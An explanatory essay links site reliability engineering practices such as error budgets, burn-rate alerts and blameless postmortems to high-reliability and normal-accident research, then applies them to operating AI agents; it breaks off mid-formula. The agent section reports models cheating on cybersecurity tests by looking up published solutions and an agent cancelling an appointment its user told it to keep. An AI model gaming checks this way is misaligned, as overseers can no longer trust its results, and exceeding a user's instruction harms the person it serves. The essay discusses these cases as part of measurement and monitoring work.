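# Site reliability engineering practices, their roots in high-reliability theory, and their use in organizations of AI agents

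## Where the practices came from

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice of having software engineers run large online services. They set measurable targets for reliability and automate routine work. SRE began at Google in the early 2000s, and many other companies have since adopted it. Its best-known practices are error budgets (an agreed amount of failure per period), blameless postmortems (written analyses of incidents, with no punishment for honest accounts) and incident command, in which one person directs the response and leaves the repairs to others. SRE also includes game days and chaos engineering, in which engineers cause failures on purpose to find out how systems and people cope.

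Much of site reliability engineering resembles what social scientists found when they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and fire crews from the 1980s on. They called an organization a high-reliability organization (HRO) if it did hazardous, complex work with far fewer serious accidents than its conditions would suggest. Companies now give some of their operating work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps using tools that can change things outside the model. The practices developed among people, who tire, fear blame and remember last year's outage, and their history helps show how much the practices depend on these traits.

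### Organizations that ought to have failed

Research on high-reliability organizations (HROs) started in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick, then in Texas, soon joined them. They had become interested in a series of disasters with organizational causes, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project began with organizations that were prone to fail but had not failed. The group chose the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric. Accounts differ on which part of the utility they studied. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names its management of the power grid, while Roberts names its Diablo Canyon nuclear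 plant.

Rochlin and colleagues credit part of an aircraft carrier's reliability to its crew turnover, which might be expected to make it less reliable. Half of the officers leave every year, almost the whole crew changes within forty months, and the ship has to rebuild its working routines from scratch about every eighteen months. In their account, all but the most junior sailors teach and learn at the same time, young officers question practices that older chiefs defend, and routines never become settled enough for the crew to grow complacent.

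Landings show how the checking works. Four engines below deck brake the cable that stops an aircraft, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen on the same circuit. The experienced ones react to anything that breaks the expected pattern and hardly follow the words. In April 1987 USS Enterprise took its 250,000th such landing. That meant about a million engine settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. Veterans guessed that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. The ships don't record errors that somebody corrects in time, so nobody can tell how much of this success is due to the teams at the engines and how much to the listeners.

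Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has the right and the duty to stop flight operations without asking, and is not penalized if the alarm proves false. According to Roberts, decisions follow the hierarchy in routine operations, but in emergencies whoever knows most makes them. Emergency services on land adapt in a similar way. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anesthesia, describes commanders who discover that a garage fire involves hazardous materials and rebuild the whole response organization to handle them.

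Very little of this is in a manual. The Navy's written guidelines forbid actions that have turned out badly before, and sailors learn the rest at sea. When the Navy tried to introduce a computer system called ZOG on USS Carl Vinson, the design required someone to enter almost complete knowledge of how the ship worked. Rochlin and colleagues thought this was close to impossible without a special effort to collect that knowledge, since probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks. The researchers also followed a carrier that lost two weeks of its training period to budget cuts. The crew coped, but at visibly higher risk to people and equipment.

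Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, condensed such findings into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: treat any small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the system.
- Reluctance to simplify: distrust the feeling of having seen this before.
- Sensitivity to operations: watch the front-line work as it happens.
- Commitment to resilience: keep errors small, and be able to carry on when they occur.
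- Deference to expertise: let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe do not claim that a high-reliability organization is free of error, only "that errors don't disable it". Their main example is a failure. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres of the Bandelier National Monument to clear fuel. At three in the morning the man in charge, with six people left to hold a surprisingly active fire, asked for a fresh crew of twenty. The dispatcher would not approve it before a supervisor came in at seven. The office then argued that it could release a crew only for a fire that had already escaped. Help arrived at eleven, the fire escaped at one in the afternoon, and by the time firefighters stopped it two weeks later it had burned 235 homes and done $1 billion of damage. The dispatcher had deferred to authority rather than to the people on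 the mountain, who had the expertise. Weick and Sutcliffe also raise the remote possibility that people on the scene deferred too much to expertise. A renowned firefighter had taken over there, and others may have watched less closely because they trusted him to notice everything.

The five principles sound right, but Roberts admits a weakness in the research behind them. Most studies pick organizations that researchers already consider reliable and describe what they do. Without comparing them to similar organizations that have the same habits and fail, researchers can't easily tell which habits make an organization reliable. Roberts retells an apocryphal story about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. At every shot, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man was in position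 to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had. Some of the practices the Berkeley group saw on the carriers may also have served no purpose.

### The case for pessimism

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already reached a more pessimistic conclusion in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarizes his argument. Nothing people build is perfect, so designers add alarms, buffers and spare parts. But in a complex system, parts affect one another in unforeseen ways, and two or more small faults can combine to defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, with fast processes that run in a fixed order and have little slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called such an accident "normal" because it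 results from the way the system is built, even if it rarely happens. The Three Mile Island accident took a combination of four failures, three of which had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

Accidents of this kind require both complexity and tight coupling. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is easy to see. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow advised redesigning, shrinking or abandoning the most dangerous systems of that sort.

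Perrow also saw a dilemma in running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to confer, but complexity requires local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Aircraft carriers offer a partial answer, since authority there shifts with the tempo of the work. This did not persuade Perrow's side. Scott Sagan used both Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defense system, and found high-reliability theory the weaker. He also argued that redundancy, which the Berkeley group valued highly, may do more harm than good.

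*Accidents, Normal* favors Perrow throughout but concedes that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents in his sense. People made big, avoidable mistakes, and avoidable accidents are far more common than system accidents. Good organization can therefore prevent many accidents even if Perrow is right about system accidents.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how competent people arrived at an avoidable disaster, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025), an article in Columbia Magazine, recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, had warned hours before the launch that cold weather put the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, at risk. Engineers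 had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Each time, they looked for the cause and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and the next shuttle returned safely. Because the repairs seemed to work, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk, according to the article.

Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. University of Chicago Press, her publisher, describes it as a slow reclassification of "not okay" as "okay". It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's complaint that the attention to rule violations after the disaster obscured something worse, which was that engineers and managers had together built up a view of the situation that let them carry on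 as if nothing was wrong. Such drift is hard to catch from inside because each step has its reasons and a growing record of safe flights seems to confirm them. Weick and Sutcliffe's HROs treat success as a liability for much the same reason.

### Software engineers on call

SRE grew out of the everyday problem of running software after launch. The *Preface* to Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* cites estimates that 40 to 90 percent of a system's cost arises after launch, although software engineering focuses mostly on the work before it. Google responded by having software engineers run the systems as well as build them. Ben Treynor Sloss, the company's vice president for round-the-clock operations, coined the name, in which "site" originally meant google.com. Once a system is "reliable enough", these engineers work on new features instead of improving reliability further.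 A footnote limits the book to websites and similar services, excluding software for nuclear plants, aircraft and medical equipment.

Being on call is the part of the job most like working at a fire station. Engineers take turns, with one responsible for the service during each shift. Monitoring software tracks measures such as the share of requests that fail, and alerts that engineer at any hour when one of them crosses a limit. The alert may contain little information beyond which servers have stopped responding. The engineer has to judge how badly users are affected and stop the harm, often by undoing the latest release before anyone knows what was wrong with it. If the problem is too big for one person, the engineer calls in others. Afterwards someone writes up what happened, and the team spends its quieter hours on changes that should make the next alert less likely.

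Large services look a lot like Perrow's complex systems. In a discussion published in Communications of the ACM, Kripa Krishnan, who runs Google's disaster exercises, recalls that switching off a network in São Paulo broke links in Mexico through a dependency no one had known about. The exercises can last up to four days, and by the 72nd hour the engineers show signs of exhaustion, which is one of the things her team wants to test.

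### Which practices have known ancestors

Game days have the clearest origin. Jesse Robbins, who designed Amazon's GameDay program in the early 2000s, had trained as a firefighter, and Communications of the ACM reports that he based the program on similar principles of incident response. Incident command also comes from the fire service, through the Incident Command System. Blameless postmortems have roots in safety research. In one published discussion, John Allspaw, who practiced them at the online marketplace Etsy, cites Sidney Dekker, a writer on human error and aviation safety, and draws on Erik Hollnagel, a pioneer of resilience engineering.

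Elsewhere, the evidence is mostly resemblance. Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, a chapter of the 2016 book, is based on interviews with a dozen Google engineers about their earlier jobs, in fields from the nuclear Navy to lifeguarding. Google already had its practices by then, and the interviews covered most of the industries through only one or two people. The chapter concludes that lessons from established industries "likely inspired some of the practices in use at Google today", which is about as strong a claim as such interviews can support.

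Comparisons with other fields are more useful for showing where their practices differ from site reliability engineering. The form of a drill depends on the harm it could do if it failed. Google's engineers cause real outages in their own systems as a drill. Air traffic controllers cannot do the same without endangering passengers, so they practice in simulators that use live data and copy their control rooms down to small details. The nuclear Navy does break real equipment, within set limits, two or three days every week. Lifeguards respond to staged drownings that they cannot tell from real ones.

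Many of these industries also write a form of postmortem, but often because a regulator requires it or because the next accident could kill. Chemical plants therefore study near misses as closely as injuries, and the British program CHIRP collects confidential near-miss reports from air and sea crews and publishes its analyses. Many industries also keep a binder of procedures for every emergency they have foreseen. Google finds that such procedures suit systems that change slowly and work where staff may have limited skill and need simple instructions. Google's own systems change constantly, and it expects its engineers to use data to work out what to do.

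The same book says Google likes to think of Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the software of the Apollo moon program, as the first site reliability engineer. Her young daughter crashed a simulated mission by selecting a prelaunch program in mid-flight. Hamilton asked for an error check, but NASA refused on the grounds that astronauts would never make that mistake, so she put a warning in the documentation instead. Days later, on Apollo 8, Jim Lovell selected the same program and wiped out the navigation data, and the warning helped the team recover the mission. The story is a tribute to Hamilton, not evidence that site reliability engineering descends from her work. As late as November 2020, Reed (2020), in *A Word from Software Safety Nerds*, told site reliability engineers that an interest in safety, and in how people learn from incidents, "may be news" to them. Individuals like Robbins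 and Allspaw had borrowed from the research, but Reed did not assume that the wider profession knew it.

### A budget for failure

The error budget has no counterpart on an aircraft carrier. It is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before the team's priorities change, and it equals one minus the reliability target. While some of the budget remains, the team can use it to take risks on new releases.

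By Rochlin's definition, a high-reliability organization (HRO) could not use error budgets. Two of his six criteria from 1993, which Roberts reproduces, conflict with them. An HRO cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity, because its failures matter too much. It is also reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". An error budget allows both. Google says it can accept this because, in most of its products and services, lives are not directly at risk when something goes wrong.

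A web company can release a change, watch some requests fail, undo the change and learn from the failure, whereas the Navy cannot lose aircraft to discover which engine settings are wrong. Robbins took the same view at Amazon, saying in the Communications of the ACM discussion that a company cannot avoid failures but can often choose when to learn from them.

Weick and Sutcliffe think the gap between HROs and other organizations is smaller than it looks, because any business has outcomes it could not survive. They have a point, and it suggests distinguishing between kinds of failure within one company. Roberts describes work by Paul Schulman and Emery Roe that makes a similar distinction, separating events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, from those that will happen, such as a power cut, where reliability means quick recovery. An online shop can sensibly budget for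 slow pages but not for permanently losing its customers' records, and it has more to learn from the carriers about protecting those records.

### Agents that operate services, and the operation of agents

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AgenticOps, the use of agents to maintain other systems, from AgentOps, the maintenance of systems made of agents. An agent organization, in which agents hold lasting roles and do most of the operating while people supervise, needs both, because its agents maintain the service but can also fail and need maintenance themselves.

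Ordinary monitoring works poorly for agents. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but keep the old one until a new time is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot. Every call to the booking system succeeds, so the logs show no errors. Another agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, also without a technical error. A reliability target based on failed requests would count neither mistake.

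The same authors tested remedies. They gave an agent 32 tasks, such as handling refunds, ran each three times, and planted a wrong decision in 72 of the 96 runs. Some actions left a permanent record that a later correction could not erase. Without intervention, the agent finished 25 percent of runs with a correct result and no unsafe operation. Repair after the end of a run raised correct results to 99 percent, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50 percent. That share rose to 87.5 percent only when a monitor interrupted the agent partway through. With planted faults and so few tasks, the percentages are weak evidence about live systems, but the reason for the gap should apply more widely. Undoing a release works as a remedy only where the harm is reversible, and an agent with the right tools can cause irreversible harm in a single step.

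In 2018, before these agents existed, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that every AI system in use has a human organization behind it, and that in high-risk work the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization (HRO). He was writing about human organizations that adopt AI systems. In an agent organization most of the members are agents, so the vigilance that the Berkeley group found in sailors would have to come largely from the agents.

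## Error budgets in services run by people

To use an error budget, a team chooses something to measure and sets a target for it. The budget is one minus the target. The team tracks how fast failures use up the budget and changes its work when none is left. Choosing what to measure and getting people to act on the result are much harder than the arithmetic.

### From an indicator to a budget

A service level indicator (SLI) measures the ratio of good events to all events. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the company's second book on reliability, gives examples such as the share of requests that succeed, or the share that get an answer within 100 milliseconds. Engineers also have to decide where to measure. A server's log leaves out requests that never reached the server. Measuring with code in the user's browser comes closer to what the user experiences, but someone then has to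 build a second system to collect the browser's reports and keep it reliable too.

A service's reliability target is its service level objective (SLO), for example 99.9 percent over 30 days. Google advises against aiming for 100 percent. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that a person whose phone works 99 percent of the time cannot tell a 99.99 percent service from a 99.999 percent one, while each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. In its example, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is worth $900 (0.09 percent of revenue) to a service with $1 million in revenue, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

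Three groups have to accept the target. Product managers agree that anything worse would be unacceptable to users, developers agree to reduce risk once the budget is gone, and the people who run the service agree that they can meet the target without burning out.

A target of 99.9 percent leaves an error budget of 0.1 percent. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be completely down for 43.2 of them. Google mostly counts requests instead of minutes, because its services run in so many places that some part is nearly always up. If three million requests arrive in those thirty days, 3,000 may fail. With steady traffic, the same budget covers 43.2 minutes of total failure, 7.2 hours in which one request in ten fails, or a whole month in which one in a thousand does. Routine background errors may use part of the budget. In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, a set of exercises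 for Google's customers, Tipton and Bramley (2018) assume a 99.9 percent service that loses half its budget this way, which would leave 21.6 minutes of total failure for everything else.

The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate the budget allows. At a burn rate of 1, this service fails 0.1 percent of its requests and uses up the budget in exactly 30 days. At 2, the budget lasts 15 days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. The share of the budget used is the burn rate multiplied by the fraction of the period that has passed. Thirty days are 720 hours, so a burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 × 1/720, or 2 percent, of the budget. At that rate, 1.44 percent of this service's requests are failing, and the budget would last 50 hours.

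### When to wake an engineer

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* tests several alerting rules on this same target and uses the failures of some to explain the one it recommends. The most obvious rule, alerting whenever at least 0.1 percent of requests fail over ten minutes, produces too many alerts, because ten minutes at that failure rate use only about 0.02 percent of the budget. An engineer could receive 144 of these alerts every day and ignore them all, and the service would still meet the target. Averaging over 36 hours reduces the unnecessary alerts, but after a total outage the alert keeps firing for the next day and a half. Waiting until a fault has lasted an hour is worse, because a total outage would use 140 percent of the monthly budget before anyone was alerted, and five-minute outages that recurred every ten minutes would never trigger the alert.

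An alert on the burn rate does better. If the team wants to know when an hour has used 5 percent of the budget, the threshold is 36. A burn rate of 35 then goes unnoticed, though it would empty the budget in 20.5 hours. Google therefore recommends several thresholds at once, each with a long and a short window:

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Requests failing | Budget used over long window | Response |
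|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 10% | Open a ticket |

An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both windows. The long window shows that the failure has used enough of the budget to matter, and the short window shows that it is still happening. The one-hour alert therefore stops about five minutes after the repair instead of an hour later. A total outage sets off the top alert within about 52 seconds, or 2 percent of the 43.2-minute budget. A failure that uses the budget slowly goes into a queue for the next working day. These rules limit the demands on engineers' attention, so an engineer paged at three in the morning can assume that the problem matters.

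Burn-rate alerts work badly for services with very little traffic or very high targets. In a service with ten requests an hour and a target of 99.9 percent, a single failure uses 13.9 percent of the month's error budget and pages someone at once, often unnecessarily. (The chapter gives the burn rate as 1,000, but by its own definition it is 100.) At a target of 99.999 percent, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems need to take a reading, so no alert can protect such a target. The engineers have to make total outages very unlikely, for example by giving each new release to 1 percent of users first, so that a release that fails completely would take 43 minutes to use up the budget.

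### When the budget runs out

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) covers an imaginary mobile game whose servers get a new release every day. If the game has overspent its error budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for P0 issues, until the service is back within its objective. P0 is the highest priority a bug can have and requires everyone to stop their other work.

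The freeze applies whatever the cause, but the cause determines what the developers work on during it. They must work on reliability if their own bug or a procedural error used up the budget, or if a postmortem finds a way to make the service less dependent on some other system. They must also do so if the monitoring failed to count errors that would have broken the target. They may keep building features, though not release them, if a company-wide network problem caused the outage, or if it came from another team that has already frozen its own releases.

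If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the four-week error budget, the team must conduct a postmortem that produces at least one P0 task. For a 99.9 percent service, that threshold is about eight minutes of full outage. If one class of outage uses more than 20 percent of the budget over a quarter, the team must include a P0 item to address it in the next quarter's plan. The chief technology officer settles disputes. Thurgood says the policy gives teams "permission to focus exclusively on reliability" and is not a punishment.

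Stopping changes is sensible because, by the policy's figure, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages, but it is also a blunt response. Google Cloud (2018) calls the freeze the canonical response to a run of bad releases but says it can also be seen as a last resort. *Embracing Risk* instead recommends slowing releases or rolling them back as the budget gets low.

### Developers against operators

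Google invented the error budget to resolve a conflict between developers and operators. Companies tend to judge developers by how fast they release new features and operators by how reliable the service is, so developers want to push changes out and operators want to hold them back. They also have different information, since developers know how much work went into the code and operators know how the running system behaves. High Scalability's *How Does Google do Planet-Scale Engineering for a Planet-Scale Infrastructure?* describes developers calling a release a "beta" to get it out sooner and operators holding launch reviews to slow it down. Most companies reach some informal compromise, but Google notes that nobody can show that the compromise is a good one, and it may only reflect which side negotiates better.

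An error budget gives developers and operators a shared number, taken from a monitoring system so that neither side has to argue about it. While plenty of the budget remains, developers may take risks, even if operators object. When little remains, developers have their own reason to test more, because another failure would stall their next launch. Network failures also count against the budget, so nobody gains by proving that an outage was somebody else's fault. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that 100 percent reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything except things like pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Operators who accept this give up their reason to resist every change.

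An error budget depends on developers wanting to launch, so that the prospect of being stopped matters to them. According to Google, it also works only if operators have the authority to stop launches once the service has missed its objective. Without that authority, operators can track the budget but can't enforce it.

### A service that failed too seldom

*Embracing Risk* treats the availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, and Google applied this literally to Chubby, a lock service. Programs spread over thousands of machines use Chubby to agree on which of them is in charge and to look up one another's addresses. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) reports 61 outages in a sample of 700 days of operation, a total that combines the days of separate installations. Fifty-two lasted less than 30 seconds, too short to affect most applications.

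Developers at Google came to treat Chubby, the company's lock service, as if it were always available. Burrows describes a system of hundreds of machines that began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby chose a new master server. This made a small failure last a hundred times as long and affect a hundred times as many machines. As of 2006, Google tried to reduce such problems by reviewing teams' plans for using Chubby, supplying software libraries that shielded programs from its outages, and using the postmortem of each outage to make applications less sensitive to the next.

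These were evidently not enough, because Google later began to cause outages on purpose. The worst case was the global installation, which keeps copies in distant places so that one disaster cannot take them all down. It failed so rarely that teams built services that could not work without it, and users noticed when it did fail. If real failures have not brought its availability down to the target in a quarter, the engineers now switch it off for a while. A team that depends on it too heavily then finds out soon after making the mistake. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the general rule that users rely on the performance they get, whatever the provider has promised.

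### A limit agreed in advance

Error budgets may also counter drift. In the normalization of deviance, people judge each small departure from a standard as it occurs, often under pressure to launch. With an error budget, managers, developers and operators make part of this judgment in advance, when there is less pressure. They agree in writing on a limit and on what will happen when it is reached, and they automate the counting. Small failures then count even if nobody complains. A two-minute outage at night, for example, uses 4.6 percent of a 43.2-minute budget.

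The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave one of the best-known accounts of drift. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes an organization's work as moving within a space with three boundaries, beyond which lie economic failure, an unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push the work away from the economic boundary by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do things. People also constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the jostling of gas molecules. Because both pressures point towards the accident boundary, these variations add up to a steady migration towards it.

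Safeguards hide the movement, because someone who skips one of several layers of protection sees no effect while the others hold. How close that person is to an accident then depends on what other people, perhaps in other companies, have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbors, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had each been saving money or time in their own area, and none could see the whole system. He thought that without the final mistake, some other ordinary variation would have triggered the accident later.

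*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation, shows that the forces Rasmussen described are enough to produce this drift, but not how often real organizations behave that way.

Rasmussen thought the most promising way to improve safety was to find the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible and let people learn to cope near them. He was less impressed by wider safety margins, since people adapt and use them up, and by safety campaigns, which work only while somebody keeps pushing. Working close to a known boundary might even be safer than keeping a large margin that wears away unpredictably. An error budget follows this advice only in part. It shows everyone a line and how far away it is, but the line is a target that a product manager chose because users would be unhappy beyond it, not the point at which the system breaks. Rasmussen warned that "No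 control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A service can meet a 99.99 percent target for a year, for example, while its backups are unreadable.

Lorin Hochstein (2020), in *SRE, CSE, and the safety boundary*, uses Rasmussen's picture to compare site reliability engineering with cognitive systems engineering (CSE), a field that psychologists founded after the Three Mile Island accident. He writes that site reliability engineers ask how to keep a system away from the boundary and what to do once it has crossed. Cognitive systems engineers ask how the system, including its people, behaves close to the boundary, and how designers should allow for that behavior. They study work near its limits because it reveals the workarounds and reserves that normally keep things going. Hochstein stresses that nobody can know exactly where the boundary is, so people act on where they believe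 it is.

He was an outsider to both fields and compared their publications, not their daily work. The contrast also seems a little too simple, because Google's engineers learn how other systems behave past a boundary when they switch Chubby off. But the contrast fits the error budget well. The budget measures how much failure users have had, and a team learns little from it about how the service would perform under unusually bad conditions.

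### Complaints without errors

The indicator can be wrong even as a measure of how much users have suffered. Google compared the number of support tickets one service received each day with the error budget it lost that day. The two were generally correlated, with two conspicuous exceptions: the service lost 10 percent of its budget on a day with only five tickets, and none of it on a day with 40.

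One reason is that the ratio counts all requests equally. If one customer in a thousand can't use the service at all for 30 days, and everyone sends the same amount of traffic, the service scores 99.9 percent and meets its target. The ratio also counts all failures equally. *Embracing Risk* compares an address book that fails to load some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. In the second case, it says, the right response may be to take the whole service down during the investigation. This deliberately uses error budget to prevent a harm that the indicator didn't measure. The ratio can also miss wrong answers. Google says every system should track correctness, but that site reliability engineers are usually not responsible for it.

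Google replies that teams should expect a poor indicator at first and keep correcting it. They can measure closer to the user, set separate targets for different groups of customers, or track a whole task, such as a purchase, instead of single requests. Above all, they can compare the indicator with tickets and known outages, and treat a mismatch as a fault in the indicator. This approach works well for harms that users notice and report, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody has noticed yet.

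### One server failure in five years

Hochstein (2021), in *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*, argues that error budgets don't help to reduce the risk of large incidents, which he says cost organizations much more than small ones. Of the objections to error budgets, this one connects most directly to Rasmussen. Hochstein was answering a book by Alex Hidalgo, which recommends tracking error budgets over time to learn about the risks to a service. The Heinrich of the title was a safety researcher at an American insurance company who argued in 1931 that serious accidents have the same causes as the far more common minor ones, so preventing the minor ones would prevent both.

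An example in *Implementing SLOs*, meant to show how useful error budgets are, also illustrates his concern. An imaginary company has two or three bad releases a year, each using about 13 percent of a four-week budget. In five years it has also had one database server failure, which took 20 hours to repair and used 65 percent of a budget. Averaged over time, bad releases use about twice as much of the budget as server failures, so Google concludes that the company should work on its releases.

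But one failure in five years is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. If they occur at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 200 years to slightly more than one a year. At the upper end, server failures would cause about twice as many errors as the releases, and the advice would be reversed. The calculation also treats a 20-hour outage as no worse than several short ones with the same number of errors, although the long one might drive customers away for good. It also leaves out disasters that have never happened.

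Hochstein would rather look for signals, meaning any information that catches an engineer's attention and suggests that part of the system needs a closer look. This resembles the preoccupation with failure that Weick and Sutcliffe found in high-reliability organizations. A signal can point to a danger before any of the error budget has been used, but an experienced person has to notice it. Signals also give an operator little evidence for persuading a manager to delay a launch. An error budget is more persuasive for that purpose, and a team can use both.

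Google has since conceded much of the point, as has Treynor Sloss, who named the discipline. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) still described the company's aim as services that are almost always up and almost always fast. But in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write that error budgets suited products that were mostly stateless web services, which keep no data between one request and the next. Google's products now face some losses that must never occur, which Falzone and Treynor Sloss call "error budgets of zero".

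An error budget of zero is unworkable because calculating the burn rate would mean dividing by zero, and the first failure would exceed the budget. For losses that can't be tolerated even once, Google has adopted STAMP, a framework by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that traces accidents to interactions among the parts of a system as well as to failures of single parts. One of its methods is used to find hazards in a design before an incident, and another to examine incidents afterwards. Google has applied the second to an incident in which Google Maps misnamed cities, a fault that a count of failed requests could easily miss.

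### Moving the target

A written limit restrains people only if they leave it unchanged, and Google lets teams change theirs. *Embracing Risk* says that a team which has trouble launching features may loosen its objective to get a larger error budget. If the budget is gone and some of the parties don't want to apply the policy, *Implementing SLOs* advises them to renegotiate it. A table in the same chapter recommends loosening the target wherever a service has missed it but customers are satisfied.

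That last piece of advice follows the same reasoning that led NASA to accept damaged O-rings. If exceeding a limit causes no harm, the limit must have been too strict. This reasoning is sound for slow pages, because the target exists to keep users content, and if they are content when the service misses it, the target was too strict. It fails for dangers that stay hidden until they do great harm, because a lack of complaints is not evidence of safety. The same team may have both kinds of target, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

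To guard against targets being loosened too easily, Google keeps a document for each objective that lists its authors, approvers and next review date, and records where the numbers came from, even if someone made them up. Managers, developers and operators must all agree to loosen a target, and under Thurgood's policy the chief technology officer settles disputes over whether to apply the freeze. A company can still relax its targets every quarter, but anyone who reads the old versions of the document in order can see that it has done so.

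## Error budgets for the conduct of AI agents

An error budget for an agent counts tasks or decisions instead of requests. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a proposal for how companies should govern their agents, keeps the usual formula, multiplying one minus the objective by the number of decisions in the period. It counts ordinary failures against this budget, along with actions based on invented facts, actions outside the agent's assignment, breaches of policy and cost overruns. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a month with an objective of 99.9 percent has a monthly budget of ten failures.

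The arithmetic of error budgets applies easily to the conduct of AI agents. The result is useful only if somebody can recognize a failure, failures are frequent enough to measure and mostly independent of one another, and the organization can tolerate them.

### Success codes and wrong answers

Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, applies site reliability engineering to agents. Its documentation gives the example of an agent that has just approved a fraudulent transaction while every light on the dashboard is green. Microsoft suggests targets such as 99.5 percent of tasks correct, 99.9 percent of tools correctly chosen, a factual error rate below 1 percent, an average cost under 50 cents a task and full compliance with policy. Software can read the cost from a log, but most of the other measures require somebody to decide what the right answer was.

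That is hard even in a test with an answer key, which live work lacks. *τ-bench* (2024) tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

Many companies therefore use a second language model as a judge. PagerDuty (2026), which sells software that alerts engineers, uses such judges on its own agents and treats their alerts as a sign that "something might be broken". It finds the judges' scores noisy on small samples.

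A judge's false alarms can far exceed a strict error budget. Suppose one task in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the judge catches every violation but also flags 1 percent of the tasks that break no rule. In 10,000 tasks, it would flag ten real violations and about 100 false ones. That total is about eleven times the ten violations a 99.9 percent target allows. A person who reviews the flagged cases can throw out the false ones, but won't see violations that a judge misses.

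Agents can also pass a check by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises. Under the ordinary prompt, they passed 41.5 percent on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. An indicator based on passes would have counted the cheated passes as successes. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) avoids relying on unreliable judges by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. This works for tests, but in ordinary work agents take shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

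### The same task, several times

Two agents can both get 90 percent of their tasks right but fail in different ways. One handles nine kinds of request perfectly and always fails on the tenth, while the other fails one time in ten on every kind. The company can eliminate the first agent's failures by no longer giving it the tenth kind of request, but it can't do the same for the second.

*τ-bench* introduced a measure that tells them apart. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate, 90 percent for both agents. For k = 8 it is still 90 percent for the first agent, but 0.9^8, or 43 percent, for the second. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates

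pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

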